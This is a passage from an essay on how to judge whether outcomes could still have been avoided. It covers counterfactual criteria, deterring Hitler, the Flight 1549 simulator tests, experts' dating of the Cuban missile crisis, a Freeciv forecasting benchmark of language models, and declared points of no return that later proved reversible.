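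This supports the view that people could calculate some points of no return in advance. Waiting for more flights, patients or years of temperature records can improve knowledge of the dynamics and the state, but people would still have to decide which outcome they want to avoid and which actions they should count as possible.

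## How to test whether an outcome could still have been avoided

A practical way to test a claim that a war had become unavoidable is to take the action most likely to have prevented it and ask what would have happened if somebody had tried it. One action that would have worked is enough to refute the claim. Nobody can measure directly whether a war was still avoidable, as a flight crew can measure its fuel.

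Many historians distrust counterfactual questions. E. H. Carr dismissed them as parlour games, and critics complain that a writer can choose any moment, imagine any consequence and reach the conclusion he wanted. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, replies that nearly all causal statements imply a counterfactual. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, points out that Carr used one himself when he wrote that Stalin had hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution, which implies that Soviet socialism would have developed differently without Stalin. Since historians can't avoid counterfactuals, they need some way of telling good ones from bad ones.

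### Rules for a sound counterfactual

In 1996 the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria. By their standards, a sound counterfactual:

- specifies what changes, what would have followed, and how the one leads to the other;
- relies on assumptions that are consistent with the change and with each other, which philosophers call cotenability;
- alters as little of known history as possible (the minimal-rewrite rule);
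- agrees with well-established theory;
- agrees with well-established statistical regularities;
- relies on generalizations that also make testable predictions about real cases.

A small change to history needn't produce a different outcome. A few hundred more votes in Florida would have given Al Gore the 2000 election, and some people claim that the United States would then not have invaded Iraq in 2003. But Levy describes a study by the political scientist Frank Harvey, who examined Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers, public opinion and the failures of American intelligence, and concluded that Gore would probably have gone to war too. Other scholars contest this, but they now have to argue about Gore's advisers, whom few had thought relevant before.

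Cotenability is easy to violate without noticing. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly without railways, partly because inventors would have developed the car sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a country with the technology to build cars could also have built railways.

Lebow thinks the criteria about theory and statistics are too demanding, because scholars of international relations have no generally accepted laws. Levy concedes that they have very few, and would settle for weaker generalizations and for documents, which sometimes record what leaders intended to do in various contingencies.

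Predictions about what would have followed also become less reliable the further they extend from the change. For example, Lebow imagines that Mozart lives to 65 and founds a new artistic style, which holds Romanticism and then nationalism in check, so that neither world war takes place. The argument needs at least five steps. If each has a 50 per cent chance, the whole sequence has only about a 3 per cent chance. Levy therefore prefers counterfactuals in which the consequence follows soon after the change.

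Lebow warns that the low figure means only that this particular route to avoiding the world wars was unlikely, not that the wars were nearly certain. Someone who says that a war was avoidable doesn't have to predict what the peace would have looked like, because any course of events without the war would count.

### Plausible worlds and miracles

Lebow divides counterfactuals into two kinds. A plausible-world counterfactual must fit readers' understanding of what was possible at the time, and the change must have a real chance of producing the supposed result. A miracle counterfactual doesn't have to meet either condition. For example, the political scientist John Mueller asked whether the Cold War would have stayed cold without nuclear weapons, although removing them would mean rewriting a century of science. Lebow thinks miracle counterfactuals are useful for exposing the assumptions behind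 a theory, but they can't show that anybody missed a chance.

Some proposals for avoiding an outcome look plausible but depend on other changes that were practically impossible at the time. Historians have argued that prompt public health measures would have saved many lives during the Black Death of the fourteenth century. Lebow answers that the authorities would first have needed to know that people could affect the spread of disease, and would also have needed the power to halt trade against merchants' wishes.

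A plausible counterfactual can show that an outcome depended on chance without showing that anyone could have prevented it. The most credible changes on Lebow's list are assassinations, illnesses, undelivered messages and accidents, and a government trying to keep the peace could have chosen hardly any of these. Similarly, if a storm would have scattered an invasion fleet, the invasion depended on luck, but the defenders may have had no way to stop it.

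The minimal-rewrite rule can also exclude real options. The historian Niall Ferguson would consider only alternatives that people at the time wrote down and took seriously, while his fellow historian Paul Schroeder would add those they overlooked. Levy accepts an overlooked option if leaders missed it by accident, for instance because a message went astray, but not if they ignored it because they thought it would cost too much. That is sensible for judging how easily events might have gone differently. But a government that rejects a workable plan as too expensive could still have adopted it. A point of no return depends on what leaders could have done, and the rule, applied strictly, measures only what they would have done.

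### When Hitler could no longer have been deterred

Britain and France tried to satisfy Hitler's demands in the 1930s and failed. Many people have since concluded that they should have threatened him with war instead, which assumes that a threat would have worked. Lebow considers this an "eminently researchable question" because so many German documents survive. The most relevant ones are these:

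| Date | Record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 1937 | Colonel Hossbach's memorandum of a meeting | Germany must gain territory by force, by 1943–45 at the latest |
| 30 May 1938 | Military directive | Hitler has made an unalterable decision to destroy Czechoslovakia |
| 18 June 1938 | Draft directive | He will attack only if convinced that France and Britain will stay out |
| 23 May 1939 | Minutes by Hitler's adjutant | Germany will attack Poland at the first suitable opportunity, but must isolate it first |
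| 25 August 1939 | Military orders and General Halder's diary | Hitler orders an attack on Poland for the next morning and cancels it that evening |
| 31 August 1939 | Military directive | He orders the attack for 1 September |

The first step is to define the terms. The group is the British and French governments, and the action is a clear joint threat of war. The outcome could be the loss of Czech territory in 1938, the attack on Poland in 1939, or any major war Hitler might have started.

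For 1938, we can suppose that Britain and France had made their threat in early September. This is a fairly small change to history, because a British envoy did tell Hitler on 27 September that Britain would support France if it fought Germany over Czechoslovakia. But by then Britain and France had already pressed the Czechs to give up the Sudetenland, their mainly German-speaking border region, so we have to remove that concession as well as move the warning earlier.

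The next step is to ask what else would have been different. In Lebow's example, if Richard Nixon had been president during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, he would probably have bombed the missile sites. But a president of that temperament might also have sent American forces to the Bay of Pigs in 1961 and overthrown Castro, in which case there would have been no missiles to bomb. Similarly, a British government willing to threaten war in September 1938 might have rearmed faster in 1937, and Hitler would then have planned for a different opponent. To change as little of the earlier history as possible, one has to assume that the British ministers changed their minds late.

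The counterfactual must also fit the records. The draft of 18 June states a condition for attacking that a credible threat would have left unmet, although the directive of 30 May, read alone, suggests that a threat would have come too late. Hitler also changed his "unalterable" decision when he agreed to the Munich conference on 28 September, after Britain had mobilized its fleet and Mussolini had asked for a delay.

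There is little evidence beyond this. Munich gave Hitler the Sudetenland, so his acceptance doesn't show that he would have backed down for nothing. Many of his generals feared a war with the West, and he may have included the condition in June to reassure them. Theory is little help, since Lebow reports that researchers who tested deterrence chose and coded their cases ideologically. I think the records make it reasonable to judge that Hitler could still have been deterred in early September 1938.

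The best evidence about whether the invasion of Poland could still have been avoided comes from 25 August 1939. That afternoon, with the invasion only hours away, Hitler learned that Britain had signed a treaty to defend Poland and that Italy was not ready to fight, and he halted the attack. News could evidently still change his plans. But the two messages arrived within hours of each other, so nobody can tell which had more effect, and six days later he ordered the attack again with the British treaty in force. If he had only postponed the invasion while he tried to detach Britain from Poland, a British threat could not have prevented it. Perhaps only an alliance with the Soviet Union would have, and Britain and France lost that option by 23 August, when Stalin signed a pact with Germany. If Hitler was wavering, they may still have been able to prevent the invasion until 31 August.

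The date changes again if the outcome to be avoided is any major war. Hossbach's memorandum suggests that Hitler intended to fight sooner or later, though Hossbach wrote it from notes five days after the meeting it describes, and some historians doubt that it records a firm plan. If Hitler did intend to fight, a threat in 1938 might only have delayed the war.

### Saying that it would have happened anyway

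That last argument is a second-order counterfactual, and anyone can use one to defend any claim of inevitability. If somebody shows that a threat would have stopped Hitler in 1938, a defender of inevitability can reply that he would have attacked in 1939. If a threat would have worked then too, the defender can say he would have attacked in 1942. No evidence about a single crisis can refute the claim, because the defender can always point to a later one.

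Such arguments can still be right. Lebow cites the historians Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker, who think the Spanish Armada could easily have landed an army in 1588, and that the army would almost certainly have conquered England. But they expect the English would soon have driven the Spanish out, because Philip II's successor was a much weaker ruler with an overextended empire. They name a specific weakness, for which there is independent evidence, and explain how it would have undone the conquest.

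Levy calls these arguments redirecting counterfactuals and wants historians to test them against their rivals, using the same criteria for both. A redirecting counterfactual is a prediction with several steps, and each step lowers its probability. Suppose there was an 80 per cent chance that Hitler would have stayed in power after backing down in 1938, a 70 per cent chance that Germany would still have been able to start a major war in the next few years, and a 60 per cent chance that his opponents would then have failed to deter him. The chance of a war by this route is only about 34 per cent. These numbers are invented, but historians could look for evidence about each. For the first, they could examine the plan several German officers made in September 1938 to arrest Hitler if he ordered an attack, although much of what is known about it comes from the conspirators' later accounts.

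The defender should also have to name a deadline and stick to the original outcome, as with the fall of empires in Collins's work. The other side should be just as strict. Levy finds it ironic that some scholars use a counterfactual to show how uncertain history was and then describe what would have followed as if it were certain.

### Flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, a US Airways Airbus A320 carrying 155 people took off from LaGuardia Airport in New York and flew into a flock of Canada geese. Both engines lost almost all their thrust. About three and a half minutes later, the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed the aircraft on the Hudson River. Everyone survived, though five people were seriously injured.

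Investigators wanted to know whether the aircraft could have reached a runway, and they could do what no historian of 1938 can do, which is to run the event again. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, gives the results in the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010). Its team set up a simulator in Toulouse with the same weather, weight, position and speed. Pilots then made 20 attempts to reach LaGuardia or Teterboro, a smaller airport in New Jersey. The team discarded five because of poor data or faults in the simulator. The other 15 went as follows:

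| Runway | Attempts | Successful landings after an immediate turn |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia 13 | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 8 |

The successful pilots turned towards an airport as soon as the engines failed. The NTSB also had a pilot wait 35 seconds before turning back to LaGuardia's runway 13, and that attempt failed. The delay allowed for the time a real crew would need to understand the engine failure and decide what to do.

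One failure is weak evidence by itself, since an attempt with a 50 per cent chance of success still fails half the time. But arithmetic also suggests that the delay mattered a great deal. According to the airline's checklist, an A320 without engines descends at about 1,600 feet a minute and glides about 2.5 miles for every 1,000 feet of height. In 35 seconds it would lose about 930 feet, or 2.3 miles of range. The aircraft peaked at about 3,060 feet, so this was roughly 30 per cent of its total gliding range.

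Even if an aircraft could have reached a runway, its crew might not have been able to land it there. The pilots in Toulouse had been told exactly what was about to happen, but Sullenberger and his first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, had to work out what had hit them, whether either engine would restart, and how far they could glide. Their training was of limited help. The airline's exercise for a double engine failure began at 25,000 feet and always ended with the crew restarting an engine, so pilots never had to practise a landing without power. Airbus had written the checklist for failures above 20,000 feet.

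The crew also had to choose without knowing whether the choice would work. Sullenberger told investigators that turning back to LaGuardia would have been an "irrevocable choice", because if he could not reach the runway, he would have had nowhere else to land. Even the fully briefed pilots failed in 7 of their 15 attempts. According to ABC7 New York, Airbus told investigators that a return to runway 13 was technically feasible, but that landing in the river seemed the most appropriate decision. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes the NTSB's conclusion that the river offered the highest probability of a survivable accident.

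When it became too late to reach a runway depends on how much the pilot is assumed to know. A pilot who already knew everything could still have reached one for some time after the bird strike, though probably for no more than 35 seconds. A crew that needed those 35 seconds to understand the problem may have lost the chance at the moment of the strike, before making any decision. Turning back at once, without first understanding the problem, was not a realistic alternative, because a crew can follow only rules it could have adopted beforehand, and a rule of turning back at every loud bang would cause accidents of its own.

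Skill limits options in the same way. When engineers certified that the A320 could ditch safely, they assumed it would meet the water at an angle of about half a degree. Pilots tried this in the simulator, and in 11 of the 12 usable attempts they came in too steeply, at between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees. An Airbus test pilot managed it in the other attempt by using a special technique, so the manoeuvre was possible, but airline pilots had no good reason to count on it.

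### Scoring counterfactuals in simulated worlds

A simulator can replay a flight because engineers know how an A320 behaves. Nobody has a comparable model of a government, so historians have had no way to check whether their counterfactual judgements are any good. In *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021) concede that there is no gold standard and try what they call a silver one, measuring how much a change in the past would alter people's views of the present and future.

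Scoblic and colleagues sorted American opinion on China into four schools, using interviews with 15 experts and the writings of many others. They then estimated how likely each school would consider five future events, and how those probabilities would change if any of four past decisions had gone differently. Most hardly changed. For example, they estimated that the school most worried about China would put the chance of it lashing out militarily within ten years at 39 per cent, or 32 per cent if the United States had pressed Taiwan harder to prepare its defences. They suggest that some famous turning points in the relationship may not have been turning points. However, they supplied the probabilities themselves, so the exercise shows what follows from their reading of the experts' beliefs, not what China would have done.

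A better test needs a world in which both courses of events take place. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) used Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations found cities, develop technologies and fight. They stopped each game at turn 60 and gave forecasters a report on it. For the counterfactual questions, they copied the saved game, made one change, and let the altered copy run on. In one set of copies they changed a civilization's government to a republic, and in another they added 500 gold to its treasury. The researchers could then check forecasts about the altered world against what happened in it.

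All nine AI language models in the comparison showed a positive average gain on these questions, of 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. The Brier score rates forecasts on yes-or-no questions by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 or 0. A perfect score is zero, and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25, so the gains are small. Lee and colleagues call this part of their work a demonstration, not a full test.

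The nine models' ordinary forecasts, which involved no change to the game, support Levy's preference for short-range counterfactuals. Their average Brier score was 0.205 for forecasts 30 turns ahead and 0.264 for forecasts 210 turns ahead, the latter slightly worse than answering 50 per cent every time. The models had no trouble reading the reports, so the difficulty lay in the forecasting. People may do no better. In a pilot, the combined forecasts of ten participants were about as accurate as spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers, though ten people are too few for a firm comparison.

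Lee and colleagues propose running the same Freeciv starting position many times with different random events, which would reveal the true probability of each result. Their questions were about cities, technologies and treasuries, but researchers could use the same method to study when a civilization could still be saved. They could try every action on a list at every turn, find the turn after which none of them prevented a collapse, and test whether people could identify that turn from the record of a single game. Even if they succeeded, they might not be able to identify the point of no return for a real state, because Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, while real opponents adapt.

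## What experts answer when asked for the date

Most published dates for points of no return come from specialists, and nobody can check them by rerunning events such as the Cold War. But researchers can check whether specialists are consistent. Specialists should give the same date when asked two logically equivalent questions. If they don't, the date depends partly on the wording.

Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, asked professional observers of world politics when outcomes became inevitable. Their main example was the Cuban missile crisis, which began on 16 October 1962, when President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. It ended on 28 October, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw them. The outcome was welcome, but as with a war or a collapse, the problem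 is to say when it became too late for things to end differently.

### Peace inevitable, war impossible

In the first experiment, 76 experts named the date when a peaceful ending had become inevitable and the date when all the more violent endings had become impossible. The crisis had to end in one of these ways, so the two dates should be the same. The experts also estimated how the probabilities had changed over the preceding days. On a graph, the estimates for peace form an inevitability curve, which rises to 100 per cent on the date the expert named, and the estimates for war form an impossibility curve, which falls to zero.

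The experts' average date was 26.9 October for when peace became inevitable and 27.5 October for when war became impossible. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. If 38 experts answered each question and their dates had a standard deviation of two days, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.3 to 1.5 days.

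The probabilities were less consistent. The chances of peace and war should add up to 1, but when Tetlock and Lebow added one group's estimates for peace to another group's estimates for war, the sum was 1.19. At least one group was therefore overestimating, though the sum doesn't show which.

Experts can agree about when peace became certain and still disagree about how likely it was beforehand, because all their estimates must eventually reach 100 per cent. Suppose experts asked about peace gave it a 60 per cent chance on 16 October, while the answers of those asked about war implied 22 per cent. If both figures then rose steadily to 100 per cent on the 28th, the average gap would be 19 points, as in the experiment. Both groups would say peace became certain on the 28th, but the first group's estimate would pass 90 per cent on the 25th and the second's on the 26th. The gap would be wider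 at 75 per cent, which they would pass on the 20th and the 24th. So the wording of the question matters most to people who call an outcome unavoidable before it is completely certain, as many historians and climate scientists do.

Only about 26 to 31 per cent of the experts Tetlock and Lebow approached took part in their studies. People who enjoy "what if" questions may have been more willing to reply, so the average dates may not represent the whole profession. This is less of a problem for comparisons between groups of volunteers who answered different questions.

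### Breaking the alternatives into parts

In the second experiment, Tetlock and Lebow had some of the 64 experts divide the violent endings into more specific ones, such as fighting confined to the Caribbean and fighting that spread elsewhere, with or without nuclear weapons. Psychologists call this unpacking. It shouldn't change the total probability of war, because "war" already included all the specific endings.

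Among experts with a low need for closure, meaning a weak preference for definite answers over ambiguity, the probabilities of peace and war then added up to 1.38. Bringing that total down to 1 would mean reducing every estimate by 28 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for a total of 1.19.

The third experiment was about a much slower change, the rise of the West to dominance over the rest of the world. Experts dated both the moment when Western dominance became inevitable and the moment when the alternatives became impossible. A control group simply answered, while others first listed specific alternatives, such as dominance by another civilization or by none. The average dates were:

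| | Western dominance inevitable | Alternatives impossible | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 1731 | 1749 | 18 years |
| After listing alternatives | 1751 | 1787 | 36 years |

Listing alternatives made both dates later and doubled the gap between them. Taken literally, the answers in the second row mean that for 36 years Western dominance was already inevitable and yet something else could still have happened.

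The four dates still fall within 56 years of one another, which is not much for a change that took centuries. But averages can hide much larger disagreements. The economic historian David Landes traced Europe's advantages back to the Middle Ages, while Kenneth Pomeranz argued that the richest parts of China kept pace with Europe until nearly 1800. If half the experts said 1600 and half said 1862, their average would be 1731, a date nobody had chosen or come near. A 20-year shift in the average could mean that every expert moved their date by about 20 years or that one in ten moved it by two centuries.

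### Which close calls experts reject

Tetlock and Lebow also found that the experts most likely to reject close-call counterfactuals (small changes with large consequences) were strongly committed to a covering law (a general rule that is supposed to explain many cases) and had a high need for closure. For example, someone who believes that nuclear weapons reliably deter war has a reason to deny that the missile crisis nearly led to war. This suggests that the experts' dates depended on their general theories as well as the records of October 1962.

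Experts can reasonably use a theory they have good grounds for, but using it selectively seems less reasonable. Lebow reports that people who see the world as orderly are hostile to suggestions that chance played a part, unless chance helps explain an outcome that contradicts their own theory. Listing alternatives weakened the link between experts' theories and their judgements, so Tetlock and Lebow concluded that theory doesn't wholly drive counterfactual reasoning. Many of the experts surprised themselves when they worked through a particular scenario.

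Lebow has long argued that chance matters more than his colleagues admit, and Lebow (2010) describes policymakers and scholars as committed to inevitability "to the point of obvious absurdity". Because he has taken a side in this dispute, his accounts of conversations with them are weaker evidence than the experiments, but they do illustrate the resistance. When he suggested that the missile crisis could have caused a superpower war, colleagues answered that the Soviet Union had no choice but to give in, because the United States had stronger conventional forces in the Caribbean and far more nuclear weapons. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, had made the same argument during the crisis.

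People who took part in events can be just as inconsistent. Lebow and the political scientist Richard Herrmann interviewed American, Soviet and European politicians, diplomats and officers who had played prominent roles in the end of the Cold War. Almost all believed that it had to end when and how it did. But they also insisted that important steps towards it, such as arms control agreements and German unification, could easily have failed without their skill and their good relations with the other side. The interviewees struggled to resolve this contradiction when Lebow and Herrmann pointed it out.

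They could have replied that if one agreement had failed, another would have taken its place. But that would support only the claim that the Cold War had to end somehow, and they had said that even the timing and manner were fixed. Vanity may explain part of the contradiction, since it is flattering to have been indispensable. People also think of broad causes such as the Soviet economy when asked about the whole Cold War, but of the week when the talks almost broke down when asked about a treaty. A historian who relies on such witnesses could therefore get an early or a late point of no return from the same person, depending on the question.

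### Correction or inflation

Listing alternatives may correct hindsight bias by reminding experts of possibilities they forgot once they knew the outcome, as Fischhoff's work suggests. If so, the later dates for Western dominance are better than the earlier ones. But listing may instead inflate the probability of whatever people list, because a detailed scenario is easier to imagine and so seems more likely. In that case the earlier dates may be better. Tetlock and Lebow say their results do not show which explanation is right.

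Suppose experts gave peace a 78 per cent chance and then, after thinking of many violent endings, gave war a 60 per cent chance. These estimates add up to 1.38, so at least one is too high, but we can't tell which from the sum. If the true chance of war was 60 per cent, listing the endings corrected the estimate for war, and the mistake was in the estimate for peace. If it was 22 per cent, the experts were right about peace, and listing the endings inflated their estimate for war.

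Lengthening the list would be one way to separate the two explanations. Reminding experts of forgotten possibilities should have less and less effect once they have considered all the serious ones. Inflation, by contrast, could continue with every further division of the scenarios. An expert who never gives a listed ending less than 5 per cent will give four endings at least 20 per cent in total, and twenty endings at least 100 per cent.

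Tetlock's later work on forecasting gives some support to the idea that imagining scenarios inflates probabilities. His 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* found that open-minded experts generally forecast better than those who relied on a single theory. But Econlib (2006) describes an exception in scenario exercises, where people imagine a wide range of futures and write a story about how each could come about. CXO Advisory, in its summary of the book, describes the danger of open-mindedness as confusion, with the probabilities of the alternatives adding up to more than one. Forecasters don't know the outcome, so the exercises had no hindsight bias to correct. If imagining scenarios inflates probabilities even then, it probably does so for the past too. It may also reduce hindsight bias, and nobody knows how far the two effects cancel out.

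Listing alternatives can also make the actual outcome seem more inevitable. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker asked people to list two or ten ways an event might have turned out differently. Those who listed two showed no significant hindsight bias, but listing ten increased the bias. Ten were hard to find, and people presumably took the difficulty as a sign that few alternatives had existed. *Debiasing the hindsight bias* found the same pattern when people listed four or twelve thoughts about how a college football game or the 2000 American presidential election could have gone the other way. But the effect tended to reverse if people blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge.

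Specialists can presumably think of more alternatives to a crisis they have studied than most people can for a football game, which may be why listing alternatives had the opposite effect in Tetlock and Lebow's experiments. In both cases, people's judgement depends partly on how easily they think of alternatives, which is poor evidence of how many there were. If a historian can't think of any way the war could have been avoided in June, the reason may be the situation in June or the historian's limited knowledge of it.

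Alternatively, the two questions may lead people to think about different things. Roese (2004), in *Twisted pair*, explains that people can judge an alternative more likely without judging the actual outcome less likely. For instance, someone who remembers an American plane being shot down over Cuba may feel that war was very near and still think that Kennedy and Khrushchev were always likely to settle. That person might give high probabilities to both peace and war if asked about them separately.

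Nobody seems to have directly replicated the missile-crisis experiments, but later researchers have looked for a standard for checking such judgements. IARPA, the American intelligence services' research agency, ran a programme called FOCUS in which hundreds of people predicted what would have happened in complex simulations if somebody had acted differently. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the competing teams, which compared counterfactual forecasts with simulated games, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*.

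To control for wording in their Freeciv tests, Lee and colleagues gave the language model Claude Opus 4.5 some questions with an "if" clause that changed nothing. Its Brier score was almost the same as for ordinary questions (0.165 compared with 0.169). When the clause described a real change, a civilization becoming a republic, the score rose to 0.360, so the model was responding to more than the word "if". The repeated runs that Lee and colleagues propose could also settle an inconsistency like the one Tetlock and Lebow found. If some people judged when a civilization's survival became certain, others judged when its collapse became impossible, and their probabilities again added up to 1.19, the runs would show which group was wrong.

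### What happened on 27 October

Historians can compare the experts' dates for the missile crisis with the records. An average near 27 October is surprising, because many historians consider that the most dangerous day of the crisis. That day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow, and the American navy used practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. In 2002, a year after Tetlock and Lebow published their study, a former officer of that submarine said that its captain had wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. Other veterans dispute parts of his account. Even without his account, the U-2 incident undermines the argument that the Soviet Union had to give in because it was weaker, since that argument assumes that leaders in Moscow controlled everything their forces did.

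Lebow et al. (2023) argue in *Facing Nuclear War* that the risks of unintended escalation were higher than people generally assume. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* reports that recent histories tend to treat the crisis as a lucky draw and a near-catastrophe rather than an American victory. Experts asked the same two questions today might well choose later dates than those in the study, and new evidence about the crisis would be a good reason to do so.

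Even 28 October is too early if "impossible" means that no government could still have started a war. Kennedy could have ordered an air strike the next morning, and the American blockade of Cuba lasted until 20 November. The experts were presumably judging what the two leaders were likely to do, given what was known about them, so their dates mark the point after which neither leader would choose war. The leaders lost the ability to choose it only later, if at all.

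## Declared points of no return that proved reversible

Unlike the experts who dated the missile crisis, people who say during a crisis that it is already too late don't know how it will end, and later events can prove them wrong. Sometimes they have misunderstood how the system works, a new option appears, or the declaration itself frightens people into acting. In other cases, "irreversible" only meant "very expensive". All four problems turn up in declarations about German forests, Arctic sea ice, Britain in 1940 and the Aral Sea, although the one about the Aral Sea has held so far.

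### Forests with five years to live

Der Spiegel's *Forest Dieback, Spiegel Article Series* (1981) quotes Bernhard Ulrich, a soil scientist at Göttingen, as saying that West Germany's first great forests would die within five years. He added, "They can no longer be saved." Ulrich blamed acid rain, caused mainly by sulphur dioxide from power stations and refineries. He thought the acid had been building up in the soil for decades and was releasing aluminium, which poisons roots. If he was right, cleaner air would come too late for the worst-affected forests, because the acid already in the soil would keep killing trees.

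Foresters had good reason to worry. The state of Baden-Württemberg reported 64,000 hectares of sick firs, and four-fifths of the spruces on the western slope of the Bavarian Forest were wasting away. The evidence that rain had become more acidic was weaker than it looked. Der Spiegel compared an average pH of 5.2 in 1965 with 4.1 in 1981, which would mean acidity had risen more than twelvefold. But the first figure came from a single weather station in the Black Forest, and the second was a national average.

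Joachim Pampe, who ran the forest owners' association, also thought it might be too late. A politician had said that it was five minutes to twelve for the forests, but Pampe thought it might be "already five minutes after", according to a report in German History in Documents and Images.

By 1986 no large West German forest had died, and in 2003 the agriculture minister declared the dieback over. The recovery was incomplete, since many trees still have thin crowns. Droughts since 2018 have also killed spruces over several hundred thousand hectares, but they came more than thirty years after Ulrich's deadline and are a different cause of death.

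Ulrich's main mistake was probably about how forest damage develops over time. Kandler, a Munich botanist, reports that those who warned of forest death believed all tree species were showing similar, previously unrecognized symptoms. But Hein (2023) points out that firs, oaks and spruces had already suffered diebacks in the early twentieth century. Germany's forests survived these diebacks, so sick trees were weak evidence that a whole forest was about to die.

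Sulphur had already killed large areas of forest on the Czechoslovak side of the Ore Mountains. Campaigners took journalists there as often as two or three times a month, according to BUND Naturschutz's *Waldsterben 1.0 in den 1980er Jahren*. But Czechoslovakia was far more polluted than West Germany. Der Spiegel's own figures for 1978 were 103 kg of sulphur per person in Czechoslovakia and 29 kg in West Germany.

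The campaigners credit themselves with making forest death a central political issue, and in 1983 the government ordered large power stations to remove most of the sulphur from their smoke. The stations had until 1988 to comply, so the filters can explain little of why the forests were still alive in 1986, though they may well have prevented damage later.

Ulrich would have been wrong even if the filters had saved the forests, because he had said they could "no longer be saved." A warning that the forests would die unless people acted would have remained true. Still, his mistake may have done more good than harm, because the filters also improved the air that people breathed.

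### Ice that might not come back

In *The Thinning of Arctic Sea Ice, 1988–2003*, Lindsay and Zhang (2005) wrote that they believed 1989 "does represent a tipping point" for the Arctic, but that they could state this only as a hypothesis. By a tipping point they meant a state in which a temporary disturbance sets off a large change that continues by itself and is hard to reverse.

Lindsay and Zhang based the claim on a simulation that they kept close to satellite and buoy observations. In the simulation, the average thickness of the ice fell by 43 per cent between 1988 and 2003. Decades of gradual warming had already made the new ice thinner at the start of each summer. Then in 1989 the winds changed and pushed some of the old, thick ice into the Atlantic. This left more open water, which absorbs more sunlight than ice because it is darker, and the extra heat melted more ice. The winds were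 close to normal again by the late 1990s, but the ice kept thinning. They concluded that this feedback between melting and sunlight was now driving the thinning.

In the University of Washington's *Open water in summer is key to declining arctic ice researchers believe* (2005), Lindsay said that "only time will tell" whether the Arctic ice system had tipped. The researchers did not rule out a return to the old conditions after a long period of cooling or favourable winds.

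Tietsche, Notz and colleagues (2011), in *Recovery mechanisms of Arctic summer sea ice*, tested the strength of the feedback by removing all the Arctic sea ice from a global climate model on 1 July, when the open water would absorb the most sunlight. They did this three times in consecutive years around 1980, and again around 2000, 2020, 2040 and 2060. The ice's September extent was back to normal by the fifth year in the 1980 runs, the fourth in the 2000 runs and the second in the 2020 and 2040 runs, so the feedback could not keep the ice away by itself in those runs.

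The ice returned because open water also loses heat quickly. In the first summer, the ocean absorbed about 25 watts per square metre more sunlight than usual. In November, with little ice to insulate it, the ocean lost almost 40 watts per square metre more heat than usual. Thin ice also grows faster than thick ice. Tietsche and colleagues concluded that a tipping point for summer ice was unlikely, and RealClimate (2011) concluded that the extent of the ice depends mainly on the prevailing climate.

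However, "normal" in these runs means normal for a warming world. In the same model, the Arctic Ocean is typically free of ice by the end of summer from 2070 onward. In the real Arctic, half of the thick, multi-year ice disappeared between 2005 and 2007 and has never come back, according to measurements summarized in the International Cryosphere Climate Initiative's *Arctic Sea Ice Crossed Major Threshold of Loss in 2007* (2023).

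Lindsay and Zhang were therefore right that the ice would stay thin for many years, but probably wrong that the feedback alone would keep it thin. If the feedback drove the loss, stopping global warming might not be enough to halt it, whereas if the climate drives the loss, it should be. The conclusion that the climate drives it rests largely on one model with a coarse grid, and Tietsche and colleagues simulated removing the ice for a single summer, which is not quite what happened in 1989.

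### Britain in 1940

On 14 June 1940, the day German troops entered Paris, the French prime minister Paul Reynaud sent President Roosevelt a last appeal for help. He wrote that the defeat of England, "left to her own resources", appeared "possible if not probable", according to the text in the online archive ibiblio. The American ambassador in London, Joseph Kennedy, went further in an interview with the *Boston Globe* that November. Time's *Foreign Relations Off the Record* quotes him as saying "Democracy is finished in England." According to The Spectator, Kennedy complained that the conversation was private and the quotation inaccurate, but he doesn't seem to have withdrawn the remark.

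It was in character. On 27 September, Kennedy had told Roosevelt of his "complete lack of confidence" in how Britain was conducting the war (Cherrett, *Kennedy*, 2025). German bombers were attacking London almost every night, and Britain had no major ally still fighting in Europe. Kennedy told the *Globe* that it was all "an economic question". He had a point, because Britain was running out of dollars to pay for American weapons.

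Britain held a free general election in 1945, and the prime minister lost. Kennedy's forecast failed largely because new options appeared. In March 1941 Congress passed the Lend-Lease Act, which let the United States supply weapons without immediate payment. Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June, and the United States entered the war in December. In November 1940 the British government controlled none of this. Someone who considered only what Britain could do alone might reasonably have been pessimistic about a long war, but there was much less reason for pessimism after counting what Roosevelt and Congress could do.

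Reynaud's statement is harder to fault because he attached a condition and called the outcome only "possible if not probable", which a single result can't refute. Both men also had an interest in what they said. Reynaud wanted the United States to enter the war, and Kennedy wanted it to stay out. If Roosevelt had accepted Kennedy's view and refused to help, Britain might have had to ask for peace terms, and people would now credit Kennedy with foresight.

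### The Aral Sea

The Aral Sea, between Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, was once the fourth-largest lake in the world. It shrank after Soviet engineers diverted its rivers to irrigate cotton and rice, and by the end of the 1980s it had split into a small northern part and a large southern one. Pala (2003), in *$85 Million Project Begins for Revival of the Aral Sea*, reported broad agreement that restoring the water to its pre-1960 level, 72 feet higher, was impossible. The World Bank was paying for a dike to revive the northern part, while giving up on most of the south.

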